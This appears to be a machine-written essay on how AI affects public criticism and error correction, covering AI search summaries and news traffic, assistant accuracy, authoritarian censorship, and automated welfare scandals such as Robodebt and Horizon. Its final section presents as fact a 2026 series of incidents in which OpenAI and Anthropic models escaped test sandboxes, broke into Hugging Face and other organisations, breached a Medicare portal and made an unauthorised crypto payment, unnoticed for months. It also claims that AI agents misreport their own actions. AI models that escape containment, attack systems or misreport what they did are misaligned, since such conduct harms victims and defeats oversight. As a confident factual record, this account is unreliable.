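Agarwal and Sen measured this effect in early 2026 with 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension. The extension hid Google's overviews for some people and left the results unchanged for others. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, searches that would normally bring up an overview led to an average of 0.62 clicks on ordinary links when the overview was hidden and 0.37 when it was shown, a fall of about 40 per cent. People who saw the overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. The Pew Research Center had already found that people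 clicked half as often when a summary appeared (Fortune, 2025), but searches that bring up a summary may differ from other searches. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw the overviews.

The 40 per cent drop in clicks applies only to searches that bring up an AI overview, which were about 41 per cent of the total. Across all searches, the overviews removed about 0.10 of 0.63 clicks per search, or roughly 16 per cent. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports a similar loss, about 15 per cent of visits, for Wikipedia articles exposed to the overviews. News sites may lose less, because Google rarely shows overviews for searches about hard news.

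Publishers' figures show a larger fall. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) reports that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. The institute says it is unclear how much of this fall the overviews caused. The experiment suggests that they caused less than half, especially as Google was already showing them in November 2024. The experiment did not count people who had switched from Google to a chatbot.

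The choice of starting month also makes the fall look worse. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that search visits had fallen only 21 per cent since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, visits must have been about 18 per cent higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The US presidential election that month is one likely reason.

News sites have also lost readers for reasons that have little to do with AI summaries. Over three years, visits from Facebook fell by 43 per cent and visits from X by 46 per cent, according to the Reuters Institute. Local newspapers in the United States were closing long before ChatGPT existed.

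Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that visits from search engines fell over two years by 60 per cent for small web publishers, 47 per cent for medium-sized ones and 22 per cent for large ones. Not all of these publishers are newspapers. But if local papers have lost as much of their search traffic as other small sites, the decline is steepest where closures do the most harm, because there may be no other reporter covering the council.

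These figures all measure attention to news sites, which is only a rough guide to attention to criticism. Someone who reads an accurate AI summary of an investigation learns about the failure it uncovered without visiting the newspaper. Interest in major events may even have grown. MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* describes an analysis in which clicks from search fell by 42 per cent after Google expanded its overviews in May 2025, while visits to breaking news rose by 103 per cent between November 2024 and early 2026. But a benefit rule that slowly underpays people is unlikely to become breaking news.

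### Income and reporting jobs

Lost visits lead to less criticism if they leave newspapers with less money for reporters. Agarwal and Sen did not measure publishers' income, and the evidence on jobs does not yet show a large loss caused by AI. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that the share of publishers' job advertisements for editorial and content-production jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. But a share can rise while the total number of jobs falls. The paper's main sample was also only 30 high-traffic newspaper sites, so the result is a poor guide to small-town papers.

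In a Reuters Institute survey of 280 news executives and other digital leaders in 51 countries, 67 per cent said efficiencies from AI had not saved any jobs. Another 16 per cent said they had cut staff slightly, and 9 per cent said they had added roles or costs. These answers concern AI as a newsroom tool, so they don't show how many jobs publishers cut because they lost readers.

Newspapers could lose reporters even if AI never summarises their reporting. A local paper may earn much of its money from weather forecasts, television listings and recipes, and use some of it to pay the reporter who covers the council. If this content stops earning money, the paper may have to dismiss the reporter. The Reuters Institute thinks AI overviews have probably hurt publishers of such practical and lifestyle content more than other publishers.

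The executives say they will invest more in original investigations and less in general news, which they expect chatbots to supply. If they do, AI could increase the amount of serious criticism. But these are only plans, and a newspaper with less money may be unable to carry them out. Cutting general news could also leave some problems unnoticed, because a routine report of a council meeting may be the first public record of a problem.

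Publishers could replace some of the lost income by selling their articles to AI companies. A fifth of those surveyed expected substantial income from this, half expected a little and another fifth expected none. Those who expected none were mostly local publishers, public broadcasters and organisations in small countries.

Publishers can also refuse to let AI companies use their work. About 75 per cent of the top publishers studied by Zhao and Berman told AI companies not to copy their web pages with automated programs called crawlers. Visits to these publishers fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks, perhaps because AI systems stopped mentioning them. The estimate for human visitors alone was similar but less certain.

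*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models how AI answers could eventually reduce the supply of articles that future answers need, by diverting the visits that pay for those articles. Good publishers have other ways to earn money and may withdraw their work from the open web. People who rely on free AI answers would then get less of the best reporting, even if subscribers could still read it.

### AI assistants' answers about the news

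An AI assistant can pass on a newspaper's criticism only if it describes the story accurately. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) tested this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of all answers and in 76 per cent of Gemini's, the highest share of the four.

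The 45 per cent includes answers with several kinds of problem, not only false ones. The most common was poor sourcing, such as crediting a claim to an article that doesn't support it, which affected 31 per cent of answers. Major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20 per cent. Poor sourcing also makes errors harder to correct. If an assistant credits a story about underpaid claimants to the wrong newspaper, readers cannot easily check it, and the minister can truthfully say that the newspaper never reported it.

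The broadcasters tested assistants from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37 per cent, from 51 per cent in an earlier round. The test is evidence about attention because it shows how well assistants convey criticism to readers. It doesn't show whether assistants leave their users worse informed, because without them many might have read only a headline on social media, or nothing.

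### Surveillance, censorship and protest

Governments can use AI to discourage criticism directly. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but this effect was smaller in places that had already bought more of the technology. Since governments don't control the weather, this is fairly good evidence that the technology reduced protest. Fewer protests mean less public criticism, but the study doesn't show whether officials corrected fewer mistakes as a result.

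AI can also stop criticism from reaching anyone. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a private joke after microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150. The colleague never received the message. Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, explains that AI systems scan such material first and human censors make the final decision in unclear cases. If writers learn to expect that critical messages will disappear, they may stop writing them.

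Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI is much less useful for finding critics whom the government does not already suspect. They imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime. Among a million people, the system would flag 99 of the 100 threats, along with about 10,000 harmless people. If the police act on every alert, they will anger thousands of people who had no quarrel with the government, but if they make the system less sensitive, they will miss more real opponents.

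Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot solve this problem, but their example depends on the accuracy they assume. At 99.99 per cent, the system would flag about 100 harmless people, roughly one for each real threat. False alarms may also help a ruler who only wants to silence people, since those who see the innocent punished have a reason to keep quiet. As Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, a surveillance system can frighten people into silence even if it works badly.

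Their account of Iran suggests that AI does not replace force. The government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many still defied the code. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, and the government survived by killing protesters.

The government also switched off the internet, a much simpler method than using AI. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports a near-total shutdown of 20 days in January and another, starting in February, that cut off most Iranians for about 88 days. His report is the 2026 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly assessment by the American organisation Freedom House. It found that internet freedom declined for the 16th year in a row, with conditions worsening in 16 of 38 countries and improving in eight. The report's scores cover obstacles to both speaking and finding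 information, so they don't separate a drop in criticism from a drop in attention to it.

Internet freedom has been declining for 16 years, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), the previous edition of its annual report, found that manipulation of online sources by governments and other powerful actors had worsened more consistently than any of its other 20 indicators over 15 years. These actors now use AI-generated material alongside paid commenters and imitation news sites.

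Laws against AI fakes can be used to censor. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí criminalized intentionally spreading AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. Vesteinsson reports that authorities still used the law to arrest two online journalists in May 2026. They had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption, and the governor said the video was AI-generated. Any politician can call evidence AI-generated in the hope that people will ignore it, but this law also lets the governor punish those who report it, which discourages others from publishing.

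The 2026 edition also includes recoveries, including in two countries where censorship did not keep a repressive leader in power. The largest improvement was in Bangladesh, where a mass uprising removed the prime minister in 2024. The Gambia has improved steadily since its leader left office.

### Chatbots that avoid political questions

Some chatbots refuse to discuss the failures of the government in the country where they were developed. Chinese companies train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, although the training does not always work. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put political questions to Chinese and foreign models and found that the Chinese ones refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. Such refusals reduce attention to criticism, and they do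 most harm where people cannot easily consult other sources, as in China, where the government blocks many foreign sites.

Censorship can also influence chatbots that nobody has told to avoid a subject. AI companies train their models on text from the web, where censors have removed criticism and state media have published a great deal of praise. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), the political scientist Eddie Yang and his co-author warn that such censorship and propaganda can shape the output of AI built in democracies. In *Propaganda is already influencing large language models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that extra training on Chinese state media made a model's answers more favourable to China's government, and that commercial chatbots described that government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

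The slant could mislead a reader who never sees a refusal and so has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. But neither study followed users to see whether the answers changed their views. The political scientist Rory Truex notes in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* that some observers expect chatbots to weaken dictatorships instead, because chatbots are difficult to censor.

### Whether AI can tell an autocrat what people think

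An autocrat who silences critics also loses the information they could have given him. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI might remove this disadvantage. A government could collect vast amounts of data on what people say and do, and use AI to work out what they want. It would then have less need for elections or a free press to find out whether its policies were failing.

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) expect AI to mislead autocrats instead. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and AI trained on those figures will repeat the falsehoods. AI systems also make their own mistakes. In a democracy, people whom a biased system treats badly can protest or go to court, which gives others a chance to notice the bias. Where people are afraid to do so, the system's errors may continue and grow.

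Fear also distorts what AI can learn from ordinary people, because critics have more reason than supporters to keep quiet. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 think a new benefit rule has failed and the other 700 are content. Half of the contented people post about the rule online, but only a tenth of the critics dare to. An AI system that reads every post finds 350 favourable and 30 critical, and estimates that 8 per cent of the town is discontented when the true figure is 30 per cent. Reading posts from ten similar towns would not correct the estimate, because the same share of critics would be silent in each.

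The trend can also mislead. Suppose the number of critics grows to 400 but, after the police arrest a few, only one in twenty still posts. The system now finds 300 favourable posts and 20 critical ones. Measured discontent falls to 6 per cent although real discontent has risen to 40, and the ruler may conclude that the rule is becoming popular. To correct the figure, he would have to know how many critics are staying silent, and people who are afraid to post may be just as afraid to tell his pollsters.

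Yang tested part of this argument using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company had built to judge how politically sensitive a post is, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. More censorship and repression made AI less accurate at censoring, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Training on more censored posts hardly helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy considerably. Law says, however, that such imported data cannot fully make up for the gap.

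Yang measured how accurately AI finds sensitive posts, and a less accurate system would let more criticism through. His result supports the claim that fear distorts data, but it does not show that rulers who use AI make worse policies. The limit he found may also have weakened since 2023, because today's leading models are trained on text from around the world, which includes much of the free discussion missing from the Weibo posts.

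Autocrats can also study what people do. If an agency underpays benefits to a claimant who is too frightened to complain, its payment records will still show the underpayment, and an AI system could use them to find the faulty rule without reading any posts. Autocrats also run secret opinion polls and petition systems, as Farrell points out, which can reveal some problems without public discussion. Harari's argument is therefore strongest for failures that leave reliable records, while Farrell and his co-authors' argument is strongest for failures that officials can hide or that only frightened people could describe.

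A badly informed ruler may still be secure in power. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models a regime so repressive that neither the dictator nor the opposition can tell how popular the dictator is. People who hate a policy may not rebel if each of them thinks the others support it. The regime could then remain stable while its mistakes went uncorrected, because the ruler would not know how many people wanted a change either.

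Even accurate information may not lead to correction if nobody dares to act on it. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine* describes a model in which repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence and makes more bad decisions. An AI system might show such a ruler's staff that his favourite project is failing, but one of them would still have to tell him.

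## Automated government decisions whose errors stayed hidden

Democratic governments can also miss or ignore signs that a policy is failing for years. In 2015 the Australian government began demanding money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit claimants under a scheme known as Robodebt. Lawyers in one of its own departments had already questioned the calculation behind these demands, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the calculation was unlawful. Robodebt is one of four well-documented cases in which a public body trusted software that wrongly accused large numbers of people.

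In the Netherlands, the tax office reclaimed childcare benefits from parents it suspected of fraud, often demanding a full year's benefits back because a small payment or a document was missing. In Britain, the state-owned Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls shown by Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, it was designed to work without human oversight.

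The Australian total below comes from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Dutch entries draw mainly on a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report and on the state's compensation scheme. The British entries draw mainly on the High Court judgments of 2019 and the public inquiry led by Wyn Williams. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state rechecked some of the 53,633 fraud cases that MiDAS had flagged and found 93 per cent of those it rechecked to be wrong.

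| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Horizon (Britain) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | Mid-2000s, with special anti-fraud teams from 2013 | 1999 | Late 2013 |
| First known warning | Late 2014, from a department's lawyers | By 2017, from a tax-office lawyer and the National Ombudsman | 1999–2000, during testing and from branch managers | By April 2015, when claimants sued |
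| Official admission | November 2019 | 2019 | December 2019 | December 2016 |
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents | More than 900 convicted, about 10,000 eligible for redress | About 40,000 |
| Channel that failed | Tribunal rulings, staff warnings and an Ombudsman's investigation | Administrative courts and internal legal advice | Criminal courts and internal investigations | Notices to claimants |
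| Channel that finally worked | A test case in the Federal Court | Journalists and members of parliament | A lawsuit by 555 branch managers | Lawsuits and a recheck of old cases |

The time from start to admission ranged from about three years in Michigan to about twenty in Britain. Detection delay is harder to measure, because it ends when people able to act recognise the failure, and officials often knew long before they admitted anything. In Australia, lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to two ministers in February 2015 stated that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention the averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally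 misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal. So some people in the government had reason to doubt the scheme before it began, but most of the ministers who approved it did not.

Governments also keep depending on the software after they admit a failure. Michigan awarded the contract to replace MiDAS about seven years after the false accusations, and expected the new system to take another two years. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025. This is modest evidence that automated systems become hard to replace, though both bodies stopped the worst practices without waiting for replacement software.

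### From a yearly income to a debt

Australian student and unemployment payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as a sign of under-reporting.

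A hypothetical student earns A$1,750 a fortnight in a full-time job for half the year (13 fortnights), then A$250 a fortnight in casual work for the other half. Her total is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She claims a student payment only for the last six fortnights and correctly reports earning A$250 in each. If the payment is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$250, she is entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. But the software treats her as earning the A$1,000 average in each of those fortnights, which would entitle her to only A$125. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$375 a fortnight, or A$2,250 in all, and a 10 per cent penalty raises the debt to A$2,475.

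People who claimed all year could lose as well. If the student earned nothing in half the fortnights and A$2,000 in the other half, the same rules would entitle her to A$6,500 over the year. Averaging would reduce that to A$3,250. High pay in some fortnights doesn't reduce her entitlement in the others, because a payment cannot fall below zero.

Deanna Amato's case followed the first pattern. She moved from full-time to casual work when she began studying, and claimed a student payment for six fortnights in 2012. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) reports that averaging overestimated her income in those fortnights almost fourfold. Her lawyers put her supposed debt at A$2,754 in 2019 and at A$3,215.38 in this later account. When the agency finally obtained her payslips, it found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Further calculations released under freedom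 of information law showed that it had underpaid her by about A$480.

Centrelink, the government's benefits service, had used averaging to choose whom to investigate before it began using it to prove debts. It had compared its records with the tax office's since 2001. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, staff asked the employer or bank what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, Centrelink stopped making those enquiries and required the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. This let it raise about 20,000 potential debts a week, as many as it had previously raised in a year. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain how Centrelink had calculated the debt, and for certain periods they gave no phone number.

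Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that Centrelink sent eight letters to an address Amato had left. She never received them, and she learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She had no duty to update her address, because she no longer received payments.

When Ana's neighbours did not phone the benefits agency, there was no record of their losses. Under Robodebt, failing to reply created a false record, because the agency counted each unanswered letter as a debt, often with a penalty for not responding. So the people least able to reply made the scheme look more successful. MiDAS had a similar design. In *Cahoo v. SAS* (2019), a US appeals court described allegations that the system spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks and presumed fraud if the person did not answer its questions in time. Many people had stopped checking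 the online accounts where the questions appeared.

### Rulings that never became public

People who did challenge a Robodebt often won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn decisions about benefits, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal those decisions or change the scheme.

Each ruling settled one person's debt, and few people outside the case could learn from it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech, explains that the tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the arguments public. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, found that the failure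 to appeal shielded the responsible department from bad publicity. Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy site, notes that a claimant brought the only case that reached the second tier.

The Federal Court of Australia later pointed out that if the government thought the rulings were wrong, it could have appealed until a court settled the question. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts.

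Terry Carney, a law professor, was one of the tribunal members who had ruled against the scheme. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), he argued publicly that the debts had no legal foundation, but the government continued the scheme for another nineteen months.

The first test cases nearly ended without a public ruling too. Victoria Legal Aid sued in February 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton over an alleged debt of A$3,725.04. Within a week Centrelink had cut the debt to A$602.87, and it later recalculated it as zero. The government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Legal Aid brought a second case for Amato in June, and by September Centrelink had wiped that debt as well, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues* (2019). This case was still due to be heard in December. In November the government told staff to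 stop raising debts from averages alone, conceded the case and agreed to court orders declaring the debt invalid.

Whatever the government's motive, recalculating debts in this way corrected the errors in the debts of people who sued and protected the rule that caused those errors. Many errors had come to light by March 2019. Of 500,281 debts, the agency had reduced 57,386, partly waived 24,788 and fully waived 31,160, according to the Law Society Journal's *Bringing robo-debts before the law*. If these groups do not overlap, it had changed more than one debt in five. A similar rate of corrections to a bank's customer accounts would normally prompt an investigation.

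Even the court that approved compensation in 2021 lacked important evidence. Justice Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence that senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. After an election, a new government set up the Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents, many of them unavailable to the claimants' lawyers in 2021. The documents supported a claim that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 the same court approved up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier A$112 million. The election had helped to correct an error in the courts, even though courts specialise in evidence.

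### Complexity, secrecy and deference

Robodebt was not technically opaque, since an expert with full access could have told why it produced a particular result. Its main fault was the division it used to average people's income, and anyone who saw the formula and a casual worker's payslips could have found it. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017 but thought at the time that officials could not possibly have done it, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

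Secrecy was a bigger obstacle. In 2017 the campaigner Justin Warren requested 12 documents about the scheme, including early business plans. The New Daily's *Tribunal rules robodebt documents must be kept under wraps* (2022) reports that more than five years later a tribunal ordered the release of one of them.

In Britain, a legal presumption made the secrecy more harmful. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that it had been unless the defendant produced contrary evidence. A branch manager accused of stealing could rebut the presumption only with records of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu's engineers had documented many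 of Horizon's bugs, so disclosing those records would have helped far more than a better explanation of the complicated software.

Until October 2019, the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the tax office's interpretation of the law, under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs lost the whole benefit. Parents could understand this rule and still lose in court. The tax office also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, which made the process partly opaque. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who reviewed the high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

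Outsiders can mistake trade secrecy for technical opacity. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, an opinion paper from an American think tank, cites COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected a defendant's challenge to the program's use in sentencing, but acknowledged that it was opaque. The company could have revealed much of its method. The paper attributes the opacity of such systems to either secrecy or complexity. A government can end the secrecy by refusing to buy secret software, but a complex system may remain opaque even after full disclosure.

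These scandals are therefore weak evidence that modern AI hides errors through its complexity, because institutions ignored errors in software simple enough to explain in a sentence. Current AI would add to the older problems by being harder to understand, and it could also make a bad scheme easier to defend. The government lost Amato's case because an annual total gave no real evidence of what she had earned in a particular fortnight. If an AI model had predicted fortnightly earnings correctly for nine people in ten, a court might have accepted its prediction as some evidence, but a scheme covering 433,000 people would still have wrongly accused about 43,000. Even so, a model that accurate would have wronged far fewer people than averaging did.

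### The people who noticed

Robodebt's faults were obvious to some of the people who administered it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In 2017 she warned that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Nobody acted, and she retired that July, The Canberra Times reports. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government. She alleges that she was mistreated after raising similar concerns in 2016, according to Neilson (2026), *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*. No court has tested her allegation yet.

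More senior staff also objected. In January 2015 one official drafted an email saying that the proposal had no support in current policy or legislation, but the wording was later toned down, according to The Mandarin.

None of these objections stopped the scheme, but insiders supplied much of the evidence that later explained the failures. Taylor testified to the Royal Commission. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, told the High Court that staff could change branch accounts remotely. In the Netherlands, a tax-office lawyer, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and when it emerged in 2020 it showed how early they had been told of the problem.

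An agency that replaces such people with AI loses several ways of discovering its errors. A clerk who handles fifty cases may notice that everyone who complains is a casual worker. She may refuse to send a letter she believes is false, or describe it to a journalist, a union or a judge. Taylor saw the evidence because her old job was to check discrepancies. If software sends the letters and answers the replies, the agency may have no employee who compares payslips with debts.

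AI systems could also make good witnesses in some ways. They can keep a complete record of every case, while a clerk's memory fades, and an agency could instruct them to report suspicious patterns to an outside auditor. But the agency normally controls both the instructions and the records, whereas an employee can take what she knows to a newspaper without her manager's permission. Incidents at AI developers have also shown that AI agents do not always report their own actions truthfully.

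Michigan provides a rough measure of how much staff involvement reduces errors. In 2017 the state finished rechecking its fraud findings from the MiDAS period. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the system had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had involved a person. The state did not assign cases to people at random, so the difference may partly reflect easier cases. Human involvement probably helped, but with 44 per cent reversed, the findings were still far from reliable. This fits the experiments on reviewers who see a machine's answer first.

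### AI that reads objections to new rules

American agencies now use AI to process the public comments that could warn them about a bad rule before it takes effect. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to label each comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

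Neither agency is known to have missed an important objection this way. An agency can receive hundreds of thousands of comments, and officials who read them unaided also miss things. But a label such as "supports" can leave out what the agency most needs to know. A nurse might write that she welcomes a new rule on reporting infections, but that rural clinics with one computer cannot meet its deadline. The label "supports" would be correct, but the agency could then adopt the rule without fixing the deadline.

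US law requires agencies to reason their way to a rule, and former federal officials warn that courts might overturn rules if agencies cannot explain what the AI did. Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. But a court may not need that understanding, because if the agency publishes the comments and the AI's labels, anyone can check the labels against the comments. An outsider who reads 300 randomly chosen comments and finds no mistakes can be fairly confident that the AI mislabels fewer than about 1 per cent. A random sample would probably miss a single important comment like the nurse's, so agencies would also have to search specifically for comments that report practical problems, which AI might do well.

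If AI helps to sort the objections, draft the rule and apply it, the same misunderstanding could pass through every stage without anyone outside the agency seeing it. The transport department's use of AI became known through its own published plans, which have at least given reporters and lawyers something to question.

### What appeals, audits and registers have achieved

Appeals give individuals a remedy, but they expose a faulty rule only if many people appeal and someone compares the results. Under Robodebt, only 1.1 per cent of debts received a formal internal review, and some reviewers used averaging again. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says the government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations,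 at least in principle. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, and in *Learning from merits review* the Commonwealth Ombudsman urges agencies to learn from the new tribunal's decisions.

Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, thinks these reforms have improved justice for individuals but have not adequately dealt with harm that a whole system causes. This distinction matters for error correction because a government can lose every appeal and still keep its rule if few people appeal. Carney is also worried about planned changes to how the government sets budgets for disabled people.

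An audit can do harm if the auditor depends on the people under investigation for information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in early 2017, while the department had paused the scheme, and concluded in April that it met legal requirements. The department then resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's investigation was honest, but it gave false reassurance when the scheme was easiest to stop. The Royal Commission proposed a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government has since made changes to dealings with the Ombudsman, which the anti-corruption commission considers sufficient to prevent the same misconduct, though this is hard to know until another official has a strong reason to conceal something.

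Michigan's recheck worked better because the state re-examined actual cases. An auditor who had checked 200 randomly chosen Robodebts against payslips in 2016 would have discovered how often averaging was wrong, whatever officials said about their legal advice. Examining particular systems can also find faults before a scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms, and six failed its basic requirements.

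Public registers have achieved less so far. People can use them to find out that a system exists, but only if an agency has listed it. The Dutch government opened an algorithm register after the benefits scandal. When the Court of Audit surveyed government bodies in 2024, only about 5 per cent of the 433 AI systems it counted were in the register.

A fuller register would not necessarily have exposed Robodebt. The government had announced the scheme in its budget, and an entry reading "compares reported income with tax records" would have been accurate without revealing the error. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the business rules and algorithms, which would have revealed the income averaging. A modern AI model's rules are not written down like this, so the most useful entry would probably be its measured error rate on randomly chosen cases, along with instructions for appealing.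 The Stimson Center's proposal for US agencies includes known limitations and appeal routes, but not error rates.

### The failures nobody has found

These four cases cannot show how long such errors usually last, because they include only errors that came to light. Suppose 100 faulty systems start in the same year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year. Once all 100 have been exposed, the average delay will be 20 years. After 16 years, however, people will have discovered about 56 of them, with an average delay of about seven and a half years. A researcher who relied on those 56 would conclude that societies find errors more than twice as fast as they do.

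The known cases are also ones in which many victims knew that the accusation was false, and some found lawyers. Robodebt and MiDAS sent people demands for money they did not owe, and Horizon's errors led to false accusations of theft. But if software wrongly leaves someone off a list of people to be offered a medical test, she may never know the list existed, so such errors could be common without causing a scandal.

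The same problem can make automation look worse than it is. Systems that work properly do not attract royal commissions, so four scandals don't show what share of automated systems fail, or whether human officials would have made fewer mistakes. Random rechecks would address both gaps, because auditors would not depend on complaints to find cases. If governments rechecked a few hundred decisions from every large system each year, including decisions still made by hand, they could estimate how many errors nobody had reported.

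## How failures of advanced AI systems have come to light

Checking how an advanced AI model behaved is harder than checking an agency's decision on a benefit claim. An auditor can compare the decision with the claimant's payslips, which the agency does not control, but the main evidence of a model's behaviour is usually a log on its developer's computers. In 2026 developers searched such logs and found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, often months earlier.

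On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began searching its own records. Within a day it had found three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

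The table lists the main cases. METR is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Made public | Discoverer | Could outsiders check the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Partly: it released one transcript and gave METR access |
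| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic | Partly, through METR |
| Attempted attack by Claude during an AISI test | July | By 4 August | 4 August | AISI | Partly: AISI published its later experiments |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | OpenAI | Partly: the government confirmed the flaw and released correspondence |
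| Unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October | OpenAI | Hardly: the account is OpenAI's own |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases together | January to 6 October, mostly May and June | Often months later | By 16 October | Mostly OpenAI | Varies |

The figures for OpenAI's 19 cases come from *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). All four cases the company added that week dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September.

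### From an agent's log to a prime minister

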